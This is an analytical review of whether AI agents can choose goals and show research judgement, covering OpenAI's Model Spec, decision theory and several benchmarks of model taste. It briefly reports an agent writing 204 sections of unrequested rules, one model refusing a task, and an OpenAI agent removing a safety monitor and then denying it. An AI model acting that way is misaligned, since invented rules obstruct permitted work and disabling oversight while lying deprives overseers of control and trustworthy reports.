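Nachkov and colleagues think it more likely that nobody has trained the models for this. Developers train them to solve a problem within a single run, so the models never have to choose the problem or decide what their successors will need to know. The researchers see no reason why models could not learn these skills through the same kind of reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through mathematics. Someone would still have to decide which choices of goal to reward. Novelty and learning progress are easy to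 compute, but an agent rewarded only for these might become very good at finding new but pointless tasks.

The third possibility is that developers train models to hold back. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". It listed the pursuit of a wrong objective among the main risks, with the example of an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. OpenAI went further in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, writing that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The company reasoned that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of the good of society, it would end up ruling on moral questions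 for everyone.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec gives models more room for judgement, but not for aims of their own. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can act well where instructions run out. OpenAI describes the first of the spec's five values, faithfulness to human intent, as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). According to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally is little use in cases the user did not foresee, but one that decides privately what the user really wants takes the decision away from them. A model may point out that the user might regret an angry email, but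 it may not treat that guess as the user's decision.

Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI removed a section telling the model to be curious. OpenAI classed the deletion as stylistic, but Mowshowitz considers it a mistake. The 2025 experimenters had to instruct their agent to be curious before it would explore.

A model trained along these lines would seldom start a project of its own, even if it were good at choosing one, so a lack of initiative in OpenAI's products is weak evidence of inability. But the Spec doesn't govern Qwen or Claude, which come from other companies. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's concession that its own models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week before the revision, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Most importantly, restraint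 can explain only why an agent does too little. It may be why Fable asked before contacting local governments, but it can't explain why Fable wrote 204 sections of unrequested rules.

Researchers could easily test whether a model is holding back by giving it explicit permission to choose its own projects. They could give one model the same tools, memory and budget in two sets of runs, tell it in only one set that it may choose any lawful project without asking, and have experts rate the projects without knowing which set they came from. If permission alone led to good projects, the model had been holding back. Developers could run a stronger test by comparing a model before and after the training that teaches it to defer to users, but outsiders can't usually get the earlier version.

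If permission made little difference, the next step would be to train the model to choose goals in some fields and test it in others. A large improvement in the untrained fields would suggest that the model had lacked practice. If it improved only in the fields it had trained on, or not at all, that would strengthen the case for a deeper inability, especially if larger models did no better. Researchers could also ask the model to rank projects with known results. If it ranked them well but proposed dull projects itself, it would have the judgement but not be using it to choose goals.

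The evidence so far fits a mixture of explanations. Encouragement got the small Qwen agent to explore, which suggests that it had needed prompting, but it then kept rereading the same files. Better records made its choices more varied, so scaffold and habit also mattered. Fable 5.2 had permission to simplify its own rulebook, and a second team of Fable agents got production moving again once someone asked, so the ability was there in some form. The first team lacked a reason to step back and use it, and until November 2026 that reason kept coming from the person who had started the project.

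## What judgement is, and whether prediction can supply it

An agent that chooses its own goal has to compare what different results would be worth, and economists have a precise way to separate that comparison from forecasting. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, define prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Judgement, in their sense, means working out how good or bad each possible result would be. The two come together in the formula for the expected payoff of an option:

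expected payoff of *a* = Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *a* is the option and *s* is a state of the world, one of the ways things might turn out. The probability of that state is *p*(*s*), and *u*(*a*, *s*) is what the decision-maker gains or loses by choosing *a* if *s* occurs. The sign Σₛ means adding up the products for all the states. Prediction supplies the values of *p*, judgement supplies the values of *u*, and the best option is the one with the highest total.

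Suppose a firm is deciding whether to launch a product that has a 30% chance of success. Success would be worth 10 and failure would cost 3, so launching is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.9, compared with zero for doing nothing. Then someone points out that failure would also damage the firm's reputation, which raises the cost of failure to 5. Launching is now worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the firm should drop the product, even though the forecast chance of success is still 30%.

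The values of *u* also determine how much evidence is worth gathering. If a trial could show for certain whether the product will succeed, the firm would launch only if it will, for an expected payoff of 3. The trial is therefore worth up to 2.1 if failure costs 3, and up to 3 if failure costs 5.

In the simplest model that Agrawal and his co-authors use, a forecast is useless to someone who has exercised no judgement. There are two states, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ. A safe option pays *S*, and a risky one pays either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less. The decision-maker doesn't know which payoff goes with which state, and thinks the risky option has probability *v* of paying *R* in either state. Whichever state occurs, the risky option is then worth *r* + *v*(*R* − *r*) on average. Since that figure is the same in both states, μ drops out of the calculation, and even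 a perfect forecast of the state would not change the decision. Radiologists face a milder version of this problem. A program might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but whether to do a biopsy still depends on how bad an unnecessary one would be compared with a missed cancer.

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can judge. They thought this reasonable because AI then had no way to work out "a utility function that resides with humans". They wrote before today's language models, and their assumption is now disputed. If a model can predict what people would value, prediction can supply some of the judgement.

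### The case against machines in new situations

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk, while a firm launching a new kind of product faces uncertainty. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, describe how sceptics apply this distinction to AI. The sceptics assume that the most important decisions come without reliable probabilities, that a model can only extrapolate from past cases, and that people have some other way of choosing well.

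The assumption about people is the easiest to doubt. Suppose failure costs 3 and the product's chance of success is somewhere between 10% and 50%. Launching is worth between −1.7 and 3.5. A firm that decides by the worst case will drop the product, and one that uses the middle of the range will launch it. A machine can apply either rule. Someone has to decide how cautious to be, but that decision expresses a preference and doesn't reveal the actual chance of success.

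The problem is worse when nobody has thought of the state that matters. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025), of the Bank for International Settlements, write in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* that central bankers most need judgement at turning points such as 2021, when inflation rose rapidly after the Covid shock and they had to spot the gaps in what they knew. The paper tests this only indirectly, by having models from 2024 play word and quiz games. Human judgement also fell short in 2021, when the US Federal Reserve spent much of the year calling the inflation transitory.

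Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that people, unlike models, can hold a belief that goes against the data and act on it until they have produced data that support it. Their main example is powered flight, which the evidence seemed to weigh heavily against by 1903. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds, Lord Kelvin had refused to join the Aeronautical Society, and the pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died attempting to fly. The Wright brothers asked why earlier attempts had failed and divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They built a wind tunnel and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift. Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633. They expect its output would describe Galileo's view as delusional, because most of its training texts would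 put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

This argument assumes that a model can only repeat the most common claims in its training text, that it can't test a claim for itself, and that people can tell which unorthodox beliefs are promising. Felin and Holweg largely concede that the last assumption is weak. They admit that they picked the flight example because it fits, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is a delusion or ahead of its time. Many inventors were as confident as the Wrights and failed to fly. The assumption about testing fits a chatbot better than an agent, which can write a simulation, run it and read the result. The Wrights got their best evidence from an instrument, so a fair comparison would give the model one too.

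Felin has since added some evidence in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays by scholars who disagree about the answer. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models only on texts from before a fixed date, between 1913 and 1946 depending on the model. Felin writes that these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time and don't come up with new theories, but gives no test results. Felin also cites a more informative 2025 study by Bonelli, which found that venture capital firms that adopted machine-learning tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes and less in the unusual ones that occasionally become enormous. A forecasting tool can evidently narrow what investors look at, although Bonelli studied predictive software in general and not today's agents.

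In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the way models choose words. A model gives high probabilities to continuations common in its training text, and the software that picks the next word usually ignores the unlikely ones. McBride infers that this procedure filters out rare ideas, including those that lead to breakthroughs.

The inference assumes that an original idea must be an improbable string of words, but it needn't be. Each word's probability depends on all the words before it, so a chain of reasoning can reach a conclusion that nobody has written down through steps that are each likely. For example, the sum of two random twelve-digit numbers almost certainly appears nowhere in the training text, yet each digit is easy to predict once the working is on the page. McBride says the current architecture can't produce scientific breakthroughs,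 but Patel cites an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which counts against this, at least in mathematics. The conclusion could still be right about business strategy, but the obstacle there would be that no program can confirm that an idea is good, rather than that the words expressing it are improbable.

### Learning what people value

Running the formula backwards from people's choices reveals their values. If a manager turns down the launch at a 30% chance of success, the manager must see failure as a loss of more than about 4.3, because at 4.3 the expected payoff is zero. If the same manager would go ahead at 40%, the loss must be below about 6.7. More decisions would narrow the range further. But this method assumes that the manager believes the stated chance of success. A manager who privately thinks the chance is only 20% would refuse even if the loss were 3, and the choice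 alone wouldn't distinguish them from a manager who cares about reputation.

Asking people to explain themselves can help separate the two. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested how much a model can learn from an explanation alone. They asked 781 people who do paid tasks online to write a short description of the tasks they like and dislike. A language model then used each description to score 50 tasks, treating each task as part of a lottery. In the standard version of this method, a task scores 0.7 if the person would be equally happy with that task for certain or with a 70% chance of their favourite task and a 30% chance of their least favourite. The participants also ranked the 50 tasks themselves and chose one to apply for, knowing that others might want it too.

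The researchers couldn't judge the model just by how well it matched people's rankings, because most people had ordered their favourites and left the rest in the random order in which they first appeared. MBA students did the same with 31 course projects, even though the ranking decided which project they would spend the semester on. So two days later, 704 of the original participants came back to choose between two or three tasks, without knowing how each had been selected. The tasks were the ones they would have received in a simulated competition with 49 other people, based on their single application, their own ranking or the model's scores. Participants tended to prefer the task from their application when few people wanted the same tasks, but leaned towards those from the model's scores or their own rankings when many did.

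A paragraph of text can therefore replace much of the information in a 50-item ranking, at least for small decisions about familiar kinds of work. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model's scores reflected people's tastes better than their own rankings did, because the two were used with different allocation rules. People took turns in a random order when the allocation was based on their rankings, but used artificial money in a simulated market when it was based on the model's scores.

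One clear advantage of the model's scores is that they can cover options the person has never seen. Rusak and colleagues give the example of someone who loves crisp, tart fruit and avoids pits. A model can predict that this person would rank a date below a cherry, since both have pits but only the cherry is ever tart. A known preference can guide a choice in a new situation as long as the reasons behind it still apply.

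It is harder to infer how much a damaged reputation matters, because that depends on what the firm is ultimately trying to achieve. The In Business Phoenix article *Generative AI Can Guide Goals, but SMB Strategy Still Requires Human Judgement* describes a study in which AI drew up lists of objectives. Ralph Keeney, a pioneer of basing decisions on explicit values, thought two of the lists were better than most individuals could write. But he would not have used either in a careful decision, because a decision-maker should compare options only on fundamental objectives. For example, a firm that counts both "fewer complaints" and "loyal customers" may count the same benefit twice and get *u* wrong. The lists became shorter and more logical when the researchers combined step-by-step reasoning with expert critique and revision, though some redundancy remained.

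In Chatterji and colleagues, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that firms refine their goals while they work on a strategy, so people have to keep checking that the strategy still reflects what they want. Until they know what they want, a model has no finished set of values to learn. A model could still help them form those values, perhaps by prompting them to consider what a failed launch would do to the firm's reputation. The owner has to decide how much reputation matters compared with money, but that is a matter of authority as much as skill.

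### Reasoning from theories

Csaszar, who wrote the most optimistic essay in Chatterji and colleagues, answers Felin and Holweg by pointing out that people also learn only from past experience. To turn experience into new ideas, Csaszar proposes a team of agents that works over many rounds, in which one drafts a plan, another attacks it, and others simulate how competitors and customers would react. Chess programs succeeded in a comparable way, by searching through a vast number of positions using a rough measure of how good each one is. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wrights built on 30 years of aviation research.

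Felin answers that recombination doesn't explain how anyone finds the few useful combinations among an astronomical number of useless ones, but a theory does. The Wrights' theory of lift gave them a reason to measure wing shapes and ignore feathers. The comparison with chess has a related problem, because a strategist has no equivalent of the rough measure that guides the search in chess. Csaszar largely agrees, and wants researchers to build benchmarks that would supply such a measure. According to an abstract published by the Academy of Management, the editors of the journal issue containing the debate likewise expect AI to enter strategy where its performance is "most measurable".

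Hullman cites studies, mostly from 2023 to 2025, in which models reasoned poorly about causes in unfamiliar settings and gave explanations that failed under small changes, but those models are now old. Nobody in the debate reports an experiment in which a model had to form a theory that contradicted the prevailing data and then test it. The Zurich researchers' method would make such an experiment possible. A model trained only on texts from before 1900, and given Lilienthal's tables and a simulated wind tunnel, would face something like the Wrights' problem. We would learn more from whether it found the error in the tables than from asking it whether people can fly.

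### Models against people

Felin and Holweg compare models with people at their best, but Lakhani argues that the right comparison is with ordinary experts, who make many mistakes. In a study by Lakhani's laboratory, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities and had a false-positive rate of about 31%.

Early studies of business judgement mostly tested whether AI models agreed with experts. Csaszar and Ketkar (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that investors on average preferred business plans written by a model to those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had AI models rank two sets of 60 business models. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings resembled those of human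 experts. Neither result shows who was right, since models and experts may share biases.

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 models on a scored business simulation and compared the results with the records of 249 MBA students. The player runs a battery company and divides money between its profitable core business and a new technology over several periods. They disguised the names so that the models would not recognise the exercise. Csaszar and his co-authors cite the study as showing that models can outperform people when the payoffs are well defined.

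For their own test, Csaszar and colleagues used real ventures whose results nobody knew yet. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, models compared 30 technology projects that were then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. For each pair, the model read two anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which project would raise more. Each of 346 managers made some of the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines. The projects went on to raise between $10 and $481,926.

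The main measure was the rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*³ − *n*), where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. The last column of the table shows how much money each evaluator's five top picks raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
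|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Gemini clearly beat the managers in rank correlation, but its lead over the best investor narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent a profession. The paper's summary and the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* both give the best investor's score as about 60% of pairs instead of 67%. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's made the forecast worse, lowering the correlation to 0.67. In a repeat with 26 other projects and no human participants, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among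 the best.

These results weaken the assumption that people have a good way of choosing when they don't know the odds. The managers had experience evaluating business proposals, and their combined ranking was statistically indistinguishable from chance. But Kickstarter had hosted many earlier campaigns, so the odds were hardly unknowable in Knight's sense. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results might not apply to a new business model in an emerging industry.

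The contest also tested *p* much more than *u*, because the researchers had told everyone that success meant raising money. But you still have to decide which mistakes matter before you can say whether the managers or the best investor forecast better, as the last two columns of the table show. The managers were worse at putting pairs in order, but their five favourites raised far more than the investor's, because most of their mistakes were about mediocre projects. Their forecasts would therefore be more useful for choosing five projects to back, and the investor's for ranking all 30 applicants fairly.

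## Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

Researchers could score every forecast in the Kickstarter contest because all 30 projects went ahead. But a firm usually doesn't learn how a product it rejected would have sold. Research is a good test of judgement because it can avoid this problem. A scientist has to choose an experiment before knowing the result, but if experiments are cheap, somebody else can run the rejected ones too and compare the results.

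To choose research well, a researcher needs to come up with ideas, forecast what each experiment would show, judge which one is most worth running, and use limited time and equipment well as results come in. Forecasting supplies the *p* in the formula for expected payoff, but ranking experiments also requires *u*, since nobody may learn anything from an experiment with a predictable result. Recent tests measure different skills from this list, and models do much better on some than on others.

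### Producing ideas

In the first large comparison with experts, reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. The agent produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 5% remained after near-duplicates were removed. Another model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing their source.

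Reviewers can only guess whether a proposal will work. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the work was done.

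| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost their entire advantage. The experts' ideas scored slightly higher on every measure, but there were so few projects that the difference could easily be chance. The study is as much evidence about the reviewers as about the model, because expert scores for a proposal were mostly poor predictors of how the same idea would score after someone carried it out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, but judging ideas on paper is still a problem, which is why later tests run the experiments.

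Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, did this on a larger scale with much smaller experiments. The paper cites a risk assessment by the nonprofit evaluator METR, covering February and March 2026, that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas. To see how well agents would set them, Kanke gave six models seven language-processing papers that came out in August and September 2026, too recently for there to be much follow-up work to copy. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a leader. It could search the literature and had to propose five experiments that would each run in under 45 minutes on one machine.

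One model refused to work on one paper, which left 415 proposals. Separate agents tried to carry out all of them and completed 412. Three models, blind to who had proposed each experiment, checked whether it had followed its plan and produced valid evidence, and rated its research value from 0 to 3. Two models searched for earlier work that had already answered each experiment's question.

By these standards, 194 of the proposals, or 47%, were sound, valuable and new. Only 73, or 18%, also went beyond the source paper in a non-obvious way, meaning that most of the model reviewers thought few or none of ten researchers would list the idea. About two thirds of the experiments built on the source paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The models also tended to have the same ideas, as Mollick's world-building agents had. For a paper on generating text faster,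 all four stronger models began with the same check of its correctness argument, both alone and in teams.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied two thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the papers, but their experiments more often led reviewers to recommend a larger study. Which pair has better taste depends on whether the goal is surprising ideas or ideas that are ready for a larger study. Working in teams raised the cost by more than half and did not clearly improve quality.

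Another test of idea generation is whether a model could have come up with ideas that researchers actually had. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, ran this test on 87 prominent deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing any that the models recognised by title. A model might need an impractically large number of attempts to arrive at one particular paper's idea, so they used a game like Twenty Questions. The model asks a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each answer, and a second model that knows the paper picks an answer.

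An answer to which the model assigned probability *p* provides −log₂ *p* bits of information, so an answer with probability 50% provides one bit and one with probability 25% provides two. If the answers provide *K* bits in total, the model would choose the same answers at random with probability 2^−*K*, so its chance of reaching the idea without help is at least that high. In one example, the target idea was a shared library of skills for AI agents. It took about 12 bits to locate the field, 33 to reach a reusable library, and 64 to reach the full idea, including a system for classifying the skills.

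The best single model, Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits, which guarantees only about one chance in 10²¹ of producing a given paper's idea unprompted. Combining three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits. These odds are for one particular idea, and a field has room for a vast number of good ones. Wen and colleagues give no figure for human experts, who would presumably need many hints too. The measure is more useful for comparing models. On a looser standard for matching the idea, the open model GLM 5.3 needed 53.4 bits, compared with 100.6 for GLM 5.2, although the two differ only in the later stages of training. Wen and colleagues point out, however, that reaching an idea is different from knowing whether it will work.

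### Picking the best idea in advance

Before any of the experiments in *rTaste* ran, each agent ranked its five proposals by how worthwhile they were. Its first choice matched the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, this was only 3 percentage points better than taking the proposal the agent had written first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), so Kanke could not detect a benefit from the ranking.

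The main reason is that agents mostly ranked their ideas in the order they had written them. In 47% of cases, their first choice was the idea they had written first, and they tended to write down the obvious ideas first. Models that had seen only the source paper suggested 61% of the experiments that agents wrote first, but only 35% of those they wrote fifth. The agents' favourites were also more likely to come out as predicted. The auditors also preferred obvious experiments and successful ones, so some of the 38% may reflect a shared preference for safe ideas. The agents' first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

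Nothing depended on these rankings, because all five experiments would run regardless, and the agents had been told this. An agent that could run only one experiment might choose more carefully.

The agents did better at forecasting. For each experiment, the agent gave a probability *p* that the result would pass a set threshold. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all forecasts, where *o* is 1 if the result passed and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster that used only the pass rate for the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals did about as well, so the agents' extra research gave them no measurable advantage.

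Passing a threshold is also a poor measure of an experiment's worth. Four agents tested the same hypothesis about one paper and all found support for it. Three had set the threshold at a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at eight and failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against their hypotheses.

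Researchers also have to make choices in the middle of a project. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected such choices from the records of several thousand agent runs. Sometimes two attempts at a task had gone in different directions and only one had succeeded. In other cases, an agent had abandoned a failing approach for one that worked. Pan and colleagues cut off the record just before the choice and asked a model which direction to take. Their benchmark, Taste-Bench, contains 502 of these choices, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research.

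They put each question to the model twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing scores 25%. Without a precaution like this, a two-way test can be nearly worthless. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* that in their own pilot of 250 pairs of designs, book covers and similar items, the expert favourite came first so often that always choosing the first item would have scored 95.6%.

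GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, scored highest of the 14 models on Taste-Bench, at 59.7%. On average, the models scored 62.3% when the record already contained a fact that ruled out one option, but only 21.0% when it would take substantial further work to show which was better. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer made no difference.

Low scores on the hardest questions could mean that the models lack foresight, or that nobody could have predicted the answers. The correct answer is the direction that turned out better, even if the other was the more reasonable choice at the time. Pan and colleagues tried to remove cases decided by luck, and when two people reviewed a sample, 170 of their 172 clear judgements agreed with the official answer. But the reviewers already knew what had happened. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to pursue both directions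 many times from each decision point.

Pan and colleagues also showed that models can learn to make these choices better. They told one copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B which direction had worked and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained a second copy, which saw only the question, to match the probabilities the first copy gave to possible next words at each point in the reasoning. On software tasks outside the training set, the second copy's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

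The trained model then gave written advice to an ordinary copy of Qwen attempting 41 unfamiliar software tasks. The copy's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, not far below the 39.0% it achieved with perfect advice. The improvement in accuracy is the clearer result, because the advice not only made choices but also identified the important decisions and the options for each, which Pan and colleagues had learned from earlier attempts at the same tasks. They didn't test advice from an untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better judgement. All the training questions also came from software engineering, where tests can confirm which direction worked.

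### Spending a budget on experiments

A researcher who sees each result before choosing the next experiment can recover from a poor first choice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares how well models do this with how well 24 experts do, all of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the test's eight machine-learning problems secret, but they published a similar one. The task is to select the best 500 million words and word fragments of training text from a raw pool ten times that size, in nine languages.

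The expert or model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming for everyone, which separates research taste from coding skill. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn express the result as a compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. A model that needs half the expert's computing time has a multiplier of 2. They compared models with the best attempt by at least two experts on each problem. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its lead over the experts could be due to chance. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

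The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it.

The models mostly succeed by combining known methods. Fable 5.0 examined 540 of their final solutions and found none with a major component new to the research literature. But the experts didn't invent anything either. The same analysis classed 20% of the experts' solutions as standard recipes with adjusted settings, 72% as combinations of published methods, and 8% as modifications of a single published method. The lack of inventions may therefore have more to do with the problems or the time limit than with a difference between models and people.

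The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied by chance between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tested several changes in one experiment, whereas the experts usually tested one at a time.

Models also seemed to rely on having a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of the problems without telling the models how solutions would be scored. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the lower multiplier isn't a fair comparison of models and people working without one. Still, the fall is consistent with models depending on a way to check their work, and they usually tried to replace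 the missing score with a test of their own. Even in this version, the model knew which problem to solve, while researchers often have to decide that for themselves.

In *TasteVal*, models beat experts at running a series of experiments, but in *rTaste* they could hardly rank five of their own. Feedback probably explains the difference, because a model that gets a score after every experiment can start with a mediocre idea and improve on it. Testing can also replace some advance judgement. In *rTaste*, an agent working alone cost about $15 per paper, including running all five experiments, so a laboratory might as well run them all instead of ranking them. It can't do that with clinical trials, so advance judgement should keep more of its value where each attempt is slow or expensive. The problems in *TasteVal* are also much narrower than the research questions on which Kirgis and colleagues'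 agents made little progress.

### Taste in design

No experiment can settle which design idea was best, so the usual substitute is the opinion of other designers. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other designs. Each brief gave the subject and purpose but mostly left the appearance open. One asked for a poster announcing a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal. Six image models each produced one design per brief, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored these and the winning works separately, without being told which was which.

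One model, ArtArk, slightly outscored the prize-winners on average, by 79.6 to 78.3 for posters and 80.7 to 80.3 for the other designs. But all six models scored lower than the prize-winners on originality, by 4 to 16 points out of 100. The models' posters scored higher than the winning ones on layout. The models could evidently produce clear, finished designs more reliably than distinctive ideas.

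The ranking depends on how much originality counts. Chen and colleagues gave it a weight of 30%, and ArtArk's lead disappears if the weight is more than about 43% for posters or 36% for the other designs. The choice of judge matters too. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 67 points to the swimming parade poster that a professional jury had picked from all its entries, and 82.5 to ArtArk's version, so the model may reward legibility more than designers do. Chen and colleagues collected no ratings from designers that could settle this. Their code is in a GitHub account named ArtArk-AI, which suggests they may have a connection with the product that scored highest.

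### When models grade models

Several of these findings depend on other models' opinions, and the comparison with people is often missing too.

| Test | The model's task | Basis of the score | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, follow-up study | Propose ideas for others to carry out | Expert reviewers | No clear difference |
| Kanke | Propose, forecast and rank experiments | Measured results for forecasts; models' opinions for value and novelty | None |
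| Wen and colleagues | Arrive at the ideas in real papers | A model's opinion | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Choose between two directions | Recorded outcomes, with models selecting the questions | People reviewed a sample of the answers |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Spend 40 hours of computing | An automatic score | Best model over twice as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | Design from an open brief | A model's opinion | Similar overall, but less original than prize-winners |

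The strongest evidence that models match experts comes from *TasteVal*, where the models' opinions did not affect the main score. Grading is a much bigger problem for *rTaste*. Kanke tested the three auditors by having another model insert one error into each of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the errors and raised no false alarms. They also agreed moderately well about research value. But the two models that judged novelty often disagreed. One classified 387 of the 415 proposals as distinct from earlier work, while the other classified only 298 that way. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

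Experts might disagree with models even when the models agree with each other. Kanke cites a study at Anthropic in which models predicted experts' preferences among AI safety proposals little better than chance, and another in which models strongly tended to approve of weak proposals. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with experts, models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. If the auditors in *rTaste* share these tendencies, the figure of 194 worthwhile experiments is probably too high.

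If the auditors couldn't recognise a valuable experiment, even an agent with excellent taste would have appeared to choose at random. The study therefore gives little reason to trust the agents' rankings, but it is also weak evidence that the agents lack taste. Human reviewers would help, though they also misjudged the ideas in the first study by Si and colleagues. Kanke proposes a better test, in which agents divide a fixed budget among their own ideas and human researchers do the same with an equal amount.

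## Carrying an open-ended project through to a result

Even a well-chosen experiment can give an unexpected result. Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence answers the question, whether to abandon the approach, and whether the work is good enough to hand over. In *TasteVal*, agents could usually use an automatic score to make these decisions. Without one, agents nearly always produce something that looks like a research paper, but experts have rarely judged it good enough.

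### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the main question of an unpublished research paper and have the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

In July 2026 they reported two of these tests, using papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper asked whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper asked for an alarm that goes off when changes in the data have made a model less accurate at predicting from tables, such as financial records. The alarm has to work without the correct answers and ignore harmless changes.

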